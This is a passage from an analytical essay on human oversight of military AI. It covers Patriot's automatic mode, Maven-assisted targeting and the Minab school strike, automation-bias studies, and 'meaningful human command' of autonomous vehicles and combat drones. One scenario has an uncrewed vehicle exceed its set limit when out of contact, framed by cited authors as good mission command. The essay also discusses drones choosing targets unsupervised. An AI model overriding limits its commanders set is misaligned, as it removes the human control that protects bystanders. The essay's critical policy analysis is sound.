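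The formula still works if "machine" means a group that takes orders together. The OFFSET robots carried no live weapons, though, and a single order is better suited to moving a group around a town than to checking what each member is about to hit. In the British test in Wales, the operator gave one approval instead of eight for an attack by eight drones, but if the drones had been heading for eight different vehicles, she would still have needed to look at each one.

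### When there is no time for a veto

A person's power to stop an automatic weapon from firing may add little against a very fast missile. If a Phalanx operator has five seconds, she will usually either let the gun fire or stop it on a guess, and a wrong guess could sink the ship. A large attack creates the same problem even when each missile takes longer to arrive, because the operator has so many to deal with. Hawley has criticised Patriot, but he thinks that defence against a mass of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation. He also warns against operators trusting the machine too little and interfering too much.

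This argument is good as long as the object really is a fast missile. In 2003, the software wrongly identified the target as one. Riggs reports that Echo's crew could have pressed a button to see whether their target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but Patriot fired before they checked. A designer who accepts that people have no time for a veto therefore needs a machine that can reliably identify the targets that leave no time. Having the software check the target's speed before firing would probably do more good than asking a person to check it in the last few seconds.

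People would still have to decide when to use automatic mode. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have had few friendly aircraft to confuse with its targets, and in a nuclear war almost any mistake would have been better than letting a warhead through. The Army used much the same logic in Patriot, which operated at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft. At first, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

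People also have to choose the zone and the targets. Before the Tornado flew, planners could have narrowed the software's description of a missile to the types Iraq had, and routed returning aircraft away from the Patriot batteries. The British inquiry found that the people who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not considered the batteries' positions. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These decisions take hours or days, so the missile's speed does not prevent people from making them carefully.

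The hardest decision may be when to switch automatic mode on and off. A commander might turn it on because intelligence officers expect a missile attack that night, then need to turn it off an hour later when her own aircraft return. She needs to know when they are due, and someone needs to tell her if one is early.

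## How people approve targets that software has chosen

When an air defence system is in automatic mode, software chooses what to shoot at and the crew tries to catch its mistakes. When American staff plan air strikes, software finds and ranks possible targets, but a person must approve a target before it is attacked. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

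Approval may mean less than it used to, though, because a commander who receives a finished proposal from software may have nobody to ask about it. When the battalion commander approved the attack on the vehicle near the village, her analyst had studied the vehicle and could tell her how sure he was.

### From data to a strike in the Maven Smart System

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used computer vision to pick out objects in drone video. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March 2026 every American combatant command used it and the Pentagon planned to give it stable funding.

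Maven is a platform with many tools. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* stresses that no single algorithm takes in raw data and produces an approved target. Separate tools combine intelligence, recognize and track objects, compare possible plans, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians and help assess the damage afterwards. Some are more automated than others.

In an invented example, a headquarters is looking for missile launchers. Satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals and old intelligence records go into the platform. A vision program marks a long shape beside a warehouse, and another tool links it to a radio signal and to a record listing the warehouse as a military depot. The software ranks the site 41st on a list of several hundred, suggests an aircraft and a bomb, and estimates the likely harm to civilians. An officer checks the proposal and sends it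 to the commander, who approves or refuses it. By then, software has done much of the finding, fixing and targeting.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how Maven has recently also gained large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. A defence official said in March 2026 that the military might give such a model a list of targets and ask which to strike first, with people vetting the answer, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). A ranking can influence which targets are struck even if people check each one before striking it. If the software ranks a launcher 400th and the staff stop reviewing targets at 300, nobody will have considered whether to strike the launcher.

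### More targets and less time for each

The military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, according to an official Steckler cites from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government. The official said computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran in 2026, by Steckler's count, or about 342 a day. O'Connor (2026) says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they reached that total within a month, which would be about 430 a day. Both rates are far below the figure of 5,000 targets processed a day, so the software can apparently prepare targets much faster than the armed forces attack them. The pace of strikes was uneven, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours.

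RUSI considers it unclear how much human oversight there was in Iran. When software proposes more targets, the same reviewers have less time for each one. A hypothetical headquarters with 20 reviewers, each checking proposals for a full 12-hour shift, has 14,400 minutes of review time a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each proposal gets 14.4 minutes. If it proposes 5,000, each gets less than three minutes for a reviewer to open the file, look at the pictures, check the list of protected sites and telephone anyone who might know more.

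Suppose also that 2% of the proposals are wrong, and that reviewers with 14 minutes catch 80% of those. The share they would catch in three minutes is a guess, so the table gives an optimistic and a pessimistic case.

| Proposals a day | Minutes for each | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
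| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 20% | 80 |

Between the first row and the last, proposals increase fivefold and approved mistakes twentyfold. To restore the original 14.4 minutes, the headquarters would need 100 reviewers, which would use up much of the labour the software was supposed to save.

Having two people check each proposal helps less if they tend to miss the same mistakes. If each catches 80% of the mistakes and their misses are independent, about 4 of 100 wrong proposals get past both. If they miss the same ones because both rely on the same out-of-date record, 20 get through. The matching Patriot displays of 2003 were falsely reassuring in much the same way.

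The actual strike figures do not prove that reviews in Iran were rushed. If the 20 hypothetical reviewers looked only at the 342 targets struck on an average day, they would have 42 minutes for each. Planners can also prepare targets for the opening day of a war months ahead. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the material.

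The shortest review times in public reporting come from Gaza. In "Lavender" (2024), published in +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said they knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli army disputed the account and described Lavender as a database that analysts used to cross-check information. If the officers were right, their review could hardly catch the most important error, marking the wrong man, because they mainly checked the target's sex.

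### When approval is teamwork

A reviewing officer and the software work as a team if she can find out why it proposed a target and correct its mistakes. For example, the software might propose a warehouse because a nine-year-old record lists the building as a depot. If the officer can see how old the record is, she can request a new picture, and her correction changes both this proposal and later ones that rely on the same record. She needs the same observability and directability that IHMC's robot operators needed.

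Approval is a formality when "yes" is the only practical answer. The officer may see the software's score for a target but not the evidence behind it, or have two minutes to decide when getting a new image would take an hour. She may also know that she will have to explain every refusal to her superior, but not her approvals. The process still stops until she clicks, so outsiders who ask will be told that a human approved the strike.

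Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and says that automation bias and time pressure "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

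American commanders reply that AI supports the kill chain and does not control it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran, although AI changed how people exercised it. Both sides could be right, since practice may vary between headquarters and with how busy each one is.

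Reviewers who approve 99% of proposed targets may have excellent software or may be paying too little attention, and counting their refusals would not show which. A headquarters could find out by inserting a few proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

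### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) retells what officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg about its findings. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures showed that walls and separate entrances now separated it from the military area, and a playground and sports markings had been visible for years. At least some analysts noticed, but the information never reached the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The officials also pointed to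 compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists stale satellite pictures among the causes the investigators found.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site struck in Minab as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. RUSI attributes the strike to human error, saying that people took too little care to keep intelligence up to date. It thinks cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm probably made this problem worse.

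These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can work as its makers intended and still recommend striking a school if its records list the school as a military base. People made that record and failed to correct it. The software's designers would still bear some responsibility, since they could have made it warn reviewers when a record was old or when a recent picture contradicted it. Legal responsibility for an approved strike of this kind is a separate question.

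The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the officials' account remains unconfirmed. The account also leaves out what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen and for how long, which are the most important facts for judging the approval.

If the account is right, more time might not have helped. A reviewer who spent an hour comparing the proposal with the database would have found that the two agreed. She needed a recent picture of the site, or a colleague who had seen the playground and could change the record. In coactive design terms, the analysts could have helped, but nobody had built a way for the targeting staff to use that help.

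Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This means software checks people's records as well as proposing targets. It could work well for a case like Minab, because a program can compare thousands of old records with new pictures without the lapses in attention that people have. It would help little if it checked each record against others copied from the same source.

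It is hard to establish whether targeting software has reduced harm to civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, found that harm to civilians increased after the software was introduced and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. That is a reason to doubt the promised benefit, but other changes in the campaign could also have caused the increase. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

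### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people accept advice from a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

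Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. How much participants relied on advice also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were and how competent the adviser seemed. If knowledge of AI affects soldiers' trust in the same way, a short introduction to a targeting system could leave a reviewer more trusting than no introduction. But the participants were ordinary members of the public, and no one died when they misidentified an aircraft.

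Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to approving a strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which were which, then heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion and decided whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The images were deliberately hard to judge, which probably made people readier to defer, and a reviewer with three minutes for each target may face similar difficulty.

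A person and a machine can do worse together than the person would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, compared human-AI pairs with whichever partner was better alone. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while results for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, suggested gains.

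Whether people and software did better together also depended on which was better alone. When the task was telling bird species apart, people were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. When it was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the software. With the hotel reviews, people too often overruled the software when it was right.

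The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they tested much weaker AI than armed forces can use now. The finding is still relevant because, as software becomes better than people at more kinds of judgment, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews rather than the birds.

In 2025, the US Air Force compared people and software on military problems in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers, who assign aircraft and weapons to tasks, worked through simulated events with and without AI tools. The Air Force reported that in the second trial the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as people working without it, and made errors at a similar rate. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said some of the software's plans were unworkable, for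 example because they used a sensor unsuited to the weather.

In the third trial, the Air Force rated 97% of the best software's solutions as viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the solutions that people produced unaided in about 19 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best software with human crews in general. The trials are good evidence that software can draft such plans faster than people and at least as well. But the figures compare software with people working without it, so they do not measure whether a person's review improves the software's plan.

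### Whether a human reviewer makes targeting better

The meta-analysis suggests that if software judges targets better than people do, reviewers who can overrule it will often make the final decisions less accurate. Advocates of human approval need to answer this objection, and they can partly do so by pointing out that a measure of accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, even though some mistakes do more harm than others.

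In the invented headquarters, the software makes 5,000 proposals a day, of which 100 are wrong. Approving them all would be correct 98% of the time. If reviewers stop 80 of the wrong proposals but also refuse 245 (5%) of the 4,900 sound ones, they make 4,735 correct decisions. Accuracy falls to just under 95%, but wrong strikes fall from 100 to 20. The reviewers do harm if the 80 wrong targets are empty sheds and the 245 sound ones are launchers about to fire. But if some of the 80 are schools, most people would accept a good many missed launchers to spare them.

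Reviewers who can only refuse targets have another advantage over the participants in the experiments, who could change a correct answer into a wrong one in either direction. When these reviewers wrongly overrule the software, they miss a valid target but don't add a wrong strike.

Adding reviewers can still lead to more wrong strikes if other people take less care because they expect the reviewers to catch mistakes. Designers might let the software propose doubtful sites, or analysts might put off updating an old record. Suppose wrong proposals rise from 100 to 300 as a result, and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of them. The reviewers would then approve 240 wrong strikes, compared with the 100 that would have occurred without any review.

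A reviewer is most valuable when she knows something missing from the software's data, for example that a family has moved into a barn or that allied troops are about to enter a village. She adds much less by spending two minutes forming her own opinion from the same picture and record. To improve its targeting, a headquarters could have software check routine matters, such as coordinates and the age of records, and give reviewers fewer proposals and more time to investigate each one.

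### Letting software start the action

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger part in choosing targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) attributes this to internal documents that Bloomberg saw. Under the current rules, people start each action. But the doctrine also describes a possible move to systems in which AI starts actions under human control, according to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of the Western reporting by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The reasons given are that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries might force the armed forces to use fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said that the revision followed several years of study.

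"Control" could mean several things here, but once software starts the action, people's role is mostly to watch and intervene. Approving targets would then become a form of supervisory control, like operating a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

The change would matter most for proposals that nobody has time to check. If the 20 hypothetical reviewers spend ten minutes on each proposal, they can examine 1,440 of the 5,000 that arrive each day. The other 3,560 wait if every strike needs approval, but go ahead if software can start a strike and people can only stop it. If 2% of those are wrong, that is about 71 wrong strikes a day that no person has looked at, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

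The new doctrine does not order such a change, and commanders could limit it to targets that are hard to mistake for anything else, such as missiles in flight. Congress is considering rules for software that only makes recommendations, which may fall outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. The guidelines could, for example, limit how many proposals one reviewer handles in a shift.

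## How a commander directs machines without steering them

A reviewer who checks every target and a crew that watches every launch both have to keep pace with the machine. Armed forces have long used a different approach, mission command, for subordinates who are out of reach or have to act quickly. The commander states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. The battalion's duty officer did this by giving the attack drone a mission instead of a route.

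### The parts of mission command

Mission command goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command. Hepworth and colleagues compared the doctrines of several Western armed forces and identified the six most common principles. Suppose the battalion commander sends a lieutenant and his platoon to deal with the armoured vehicle near the village.

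The commander starts with her intent, which under Australian doctrine covers the purpose, the general method and the result she wants. Here the purpose is to let ambulances use the road by noon. She tells the lieutenant what to achieve and leaves the details to him. They need a shared understanding of the problem and its dangers. If the plan stops making sense, the lieutenant has a duty to show initiative, but only in ways that serve her intent. She accepts some risk by letting him decide. This depends on mutual trust, because she relies on his competence and he relies on her to back him if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

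In 2020 Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, assessed which of these principles could apply to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revised his assessments in 2026. The table shows both sets of assessments and the abilities and gaps they are based on.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | What a machine can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | Earn a commander's confidence by working reliably | Any trust in the commander |
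| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | Keep a working model of the mission and its limits | A person's understanding of what is at stake |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Turn a stated goal into a plan | A dependable grasp of the goal when events become confused |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Carry out a clear, narrow order | A dependable sense of what a broad order implies |
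| Initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | Solve a local problem nobody planned for | Certainty of staying within the intent in a complex situation |
| Accepted risk | Yes | Yes | Estimate risks and compare them | Anything of its own to lose |

The four upgraded verdicts rest partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a story that Hepworth and colleagues wrote themselves, in which the machine succeeds. They also write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in research on human-robot interaction, which is hard to reconcile with a "yes" for shared understanding. An upward revision still seems right, because software has become much better at following loosely worded instructions since 2020.

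Both assessments treat accepted risk as easy, but that may be their most doubtful verdict. Software can calculate that one route is twice as dangerous as another. Deciding whether to risk a soldier's life on the more dangerous route is a separate judgment, and even in the story the commander makes it.

### Replacing control with command

Many governments and campaigners demand meaningful human control over weapons, which broadly means that people understand and control a weapon well enough to be accountable for its use. Hepworth and colleagues take this to require a supervisor who watches the machine and can intervene. They object that such supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can attack, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine attractive.

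Some propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Under this approach, a commander gives the machine a purpose and limits, and the machine acts within them, with or without a communications link. It may split its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. The military unit and the organization behind it provide the safeguards through testing, certification, training and rules on who may delegate what. The commander keeps authority over the mission and remains accountable for it.

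The two ideas overlap more than the change of name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues list training, testing and accountability among the common elements in definitions of meaningful human control, and none of those needs a live link. The main difference is that, under their proposal, the supervisor can no longer step in.

In 2023, Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a different idea, modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient states what doctors may do if she can no longer speak for herself. A commander would authorize particular actions in advance, as a kind of contract. The scheme was meant for operations too fast for people to follow, or so slow that nobody could stay attentive. For example, a commander might sign a directive that lets a vehicle leave the track if a tree blocks it, whereas under the scheme of Hepworth and colleagues, the vehicle would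 work that out from the purpose of the journey. Devitt's version is easier to check beforehand but less useful for events that nobody listed.

### The vehicle and the wounded soldier

In the story, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences make evacuation by air too dangerous. The commander instead gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order that states what it must achieve.

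The vehicle proposes three routes. The first, across open ground, is the fastest but could draw fire on the rest of the unit. The second runs under trees, where debris may block the way. The third is steep and well hidden, but so slow that the vehicle might run out of power. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above the expected level. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the mission back and sets off.

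The ground is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust. It slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey, and informs the commander. Then it meets a fallen tree. A detour would add 7%, so it asks the commander for guidance, but it has entered a dead zone and the message does not get through at first. It takes the detour anyway. Partway round, the commander receives the message and approves. The vehicle delivers the soldier to the surgeons.

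If the journey was meant to take 40 minutes, the limit allowed two extra minutes, and the detour exceeded that by 48 seconds. When it lost contact, the vehicle broke one of its limits because the purpose seemed more important. Few commanders would complain about 48 seconds, but Hepworth and colleagues present breaking the limit as mission command working well.

That freedom would be alarming in the battalion's attack drone, which has orders to turn back if anyone is standing near the target. Those orders would give bystanders little protection if the drone could override them to destroy the vehicle. Approval after the fact also works only for actions a commander can still reverse, such as a detour in progress. A commander therefore has to tell the machine which limits it may override.

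The order in the story was also incomplete. It required the vehicle to send a recommendation, but it needed one more sentence specifying whether to wait for an answer and what to do if none came.

### More freedom or less when things become uncertain

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, describe a simulated planning team that works on nearly the opposite principle. The software's authority to act is meant to shrink when the situation becomes less certain. In their example, it changes over time according to this rule:

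**Change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty**

Trust measures how much the operator trusts the software, and shared awareness measures how closely the operator's and the software's pictures of the situation match. The team is planning a cyberattack on an air defence network in a coastal city, and the attack could also cut off hospital data. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. Trust adds 0.18, shared awareness adds 0.0875 and uncertainty subtracts 0.0875, so the net change is 0.18 and the software gains authority.

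Maathuis and Cools want authority to fall whenever uncertainty jumps, but it does not always fall with these numbers. If uncertainty rose to 1, almost three times its starting value, the result would still be slightly above zero. Trust or shared awareness would have to drop as well. In the simulation, trust collapsed after about half an hour, and the software then lost its authority very quickly. The expected military advantage fell sharply, while the expected harm to civilians stayed high. Because the researchers chose the numbers, this shows only what follows from their assumptions, but it suggests that abruptly taking work away from a machine halfway through an operation may not make the operation safer.

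The two designs suit different jobs. The soldier may die if the ground vehicle stops when it loses contact, so giving the vehicle some extra freedom makes sense. If planning software stops, the attack is only delayed. The sensible rule depends on whether stopping or guessing wrong does more harm, which a commander can usually judge before the mission starts.

### Can written limits replace a subordinate's judgment?

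If the armoured vehicle drives onto the only bridge on the road, a lieutenant who knows about the ambulances will wait until it is across, even though nobody mentioned the bridge. A drone that has been given only a target, a deadline and a zone to avoid will attack at once and may wreck the bridge.

The commander could tell the drone about the ambulances as well. Today's language models can often work out what an instruction leaves unsaid, and one that knew the purpose might well spare the bridge. But it is hard for her to know how often a model will infer what she left unsaid in conditions unlike those in which engineers tested it.

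The commander has a better basis for trusting the lieutenant than the drone. An article in War on the Rocks describes how soldiers prepare for mission command through decision games, map exercises and rehearsals, which build tacit knowledge. This knowledge applies only to particular contexts, so a list of limits will leave much of it out. Hepworth and colleagues recommend that commanders train with their machines as well. Because nobody can predict a machine's every action, they also recommend that engineers shape its preferences to resemble the legal, ethical and military considerations that guide the commander. Machines can rehearse more, though. A battalion could run the same order through thousands of simulations and look for those in which the drone hit the bridge, while the lieutenant might manage three rehearsals.

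A lieutenant can also question an order. He might point out that the village school opens at eight, or refuse to attack because the order is unlawful. Designers can build some of this into a machine. The vehicle in the story presented alternatives and prompted the commander for preferences before it left. Once a machine is out of contact, though, it can only respond to a problem itself, for example by turning back, and only if someone has given it a way to recognize the problem.

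The threat of punishment is harder to reproduce with machines. A lieutenant knows that a court martial could end his career or send him to prison, which gives him a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. A commander can withdraw a faulty drone and engineers can retrain its software, but neither prospect makes the drone more careful beforehand. The threat of punishment therefore has to fall on the people who wrote the drone's limits, tested its software and ordered its launch.

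Written limits can probably replace judgment when the commander can foresee the main ways a mission might go wrong and the machine can safely stop if anything else goes wrong. A supply run along a quiet road may meet both conditions. An attack in a village often meets neither, because people there do unexpected things and a drone that has started its dive cannot stop.

### Handlers, teammates and who gives the orders

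A dog may be a better comparison than a lieutenant. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Wood proposes that people should at first treat autonomous systems more like dogs, and think of themselves as handlers instead of users. He is writing about opaque systems that adapt to their surroundings with incomplete information, so some of their behaviour will always be hard to predict. He thinks the word "handler" makes it clear that a person is responsible for what the system does.

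Comparing machines to military dogs usefully lowers expectations. A handler relies on knowing what a particular dog does well, what distracts it and when to keep it on a lead, without expecting it to understand why a commander wants a road open.

Wood also separates two kinds of trust, following research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether something is capable and reliable, while moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting program could reliably find and hit vehicles without accounting for civilians beside them. Another might strike less often because its designers made it more restrained. There is no single answer to which is more trustworthy, and Wood adds that peacekeepers and soldiers in a full-scale war could reasonably reach opposite views of the same drone.

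A good record of hits is therefore no reason for a commander to relax the limits that protect civilians. The comparison with a dog handler fits some machines badly. A dog and its handler may work together for years, but a one-way attack drone destroys itself on its first mission, and a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight. Wood accepts that the analogy has gaps and treats it as a starting point. He hopes people will eventually regard these systems as collaborators.

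Writers disagree about whether to call machines teammates. The Australian Army paper *From Tools to Teammates* states the ambition in its title, and Hepworth and colleagues also describe robots as teammates and partners. They would even give robots an equivalent of rank to show what each is suited to do. But human teammates trust each other and share the same danger, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that a machine cannot return a commander's trust.

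Hepworth and colleagues give an example of the harm the word could do. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it tend to follow a familiar radio beacon, but the soldiers start to think it has bonded with him, as a working dog might. The mistake is harmless until they rely on the vehicle's supposed loyalty, for instance by assuming that it will stay with the sergeant under fire. "Handler" could encourage the same mistake. "Teaming" is still a fair name for the work, since it doesn't imply anything about how the machine regards anyone.

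Soldiers may care more about who is in charge. Hepworth and colleagues report that American military cadets surveyed by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) were more willing to deploy in a "centaur" team, where people direct the machines, than in a "minotaur" team, where a machine directs the people. The survey measured the preferences of people at the start of their careers, not which team would fight better. It suggests that armed forces would find it easier to recruit for teams under human command, at least for now. The line between the two kinds of team is also less clear than the names imply. If software drafts the plan and an officer approves it in two minutes, the soldiers who carry it out may be serving in something closer to a minotaur team without having been told.

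### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force will apply these ideas at much higher speeds with its uncrewed wingmen, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. General Atomics has built one model, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril has built another, the FQ-44. Pilots of the F-22, a crewed fighter, will be the first to direct these aircraft from the air. Trevithick (2026) describes the first test in which an F-22 pilot did so in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.

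A pilot flying a fighter has little attention to spare for directing a second aircraft, so orders must be brief. For example, the pilot might tell two drones to guard the left side of the formation, stay east of a certain line and attack only aircraft the pilot has named. The drones then choose their own altitude, speed and spacing, and decide which one turns first to meet a threat.

Software can already do some of this. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind program enabled several of the aircraft to fly in formation and carry out tactics against enemy aircraft too far away to see. Weapons tests have also begun, and Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave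 Desert.

The AIM-120 AMRAAM steers itself, so in combat a pilot could order a drone to fire one and let the drone choose its own position. The target over the Mojave was digital, so the launch gave little indication of how well an aircraft can tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one. Patriot's worst failures in 2003 were errors in telling friend from enemy.

These tests also leave open what a drone should do after it loses contact with the pilot. If the Air Force uses it as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, it may finish an attack on an aircraft the pilot has already selected, but it may not pick another. It could then fly home, which is predictable and safe for everyone nearby, but an enemy who knew this could use a jammer to send the drones away. If the drone instead became free to choose targets, as the ground vehicle became free to choose its route, jamming would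 leave an armed aircraft deciding what to attack while flying among friendly ones. As a compromise, the drone could continue its patrol and dodge missiles without firing any, which might still draw the enemy's attention away from the pilot.

Larger trials could show how such rules work in practice. Trevithick (2026) reports in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force planned to use a large exercise, Emerald Flag, to test how the drones operate with crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the drones are taking part in their largest evaluations so far. The most useful result would be a count of how often a drone that had lost contact did what its pilot would have wanted.

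### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Aircraft and drones that take orders in this way still need people to buy them, maintain them, write rules for them and learn to use them. The Pentagon's plans for its Autonomous Warfare Command illustrate the range of this work. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced the command on 30 September 2026. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said the change would affect doctrine and organization as well as equipment. Each military department is introducing new job categories because Hegseth wants "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters".

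A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gave the team until 4 December to instruct the services on careers in robotics and until the end of the month to consult Congress about the command's powers. The team must nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

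Each service will have a headquarters that belongs to the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, reports that the Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and appointing an executive to buy autonomous equipment. The Army plans new structures in at least six parts of the force, including aviation, armour, supply and training. It will also make its newest specialty, for soldiers who work with small uncrewed aircraft, available to all units that could use it.

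These plans show what officials expect to need more than what the machines will turn out to need. Some of the new posts may replace old ones, so they do not prove that autonomous forces need more people overall. The command's official mission is mostly to build and sustain cheap uncrewed equipment quickly. How to give that equipment orders is a matter for doctrine, and Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (2026) warns in its foreword that "technology absent doctrine creates vulnerability".

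Training only robotics specialists would leave out the battalion commander, who has to decide which of a drone's limits are flexible and think of the bridge before the drone takes off.

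## Who is responsible when a machine takes over a step

Even if the commander thinks of the bridge, the drone may still kill the wrong people. Asking who was responsible mixes up four questions: who carried out the task, who had authority over it, who is morally responsible for the result, and who is legally liable. Authority is the right to order, refuse or stop something. If a person is morally responsible, others can fairly demand an explanation from her, and blame her if she acted badly. If she is legally liable, a court can punish her or make her pay.

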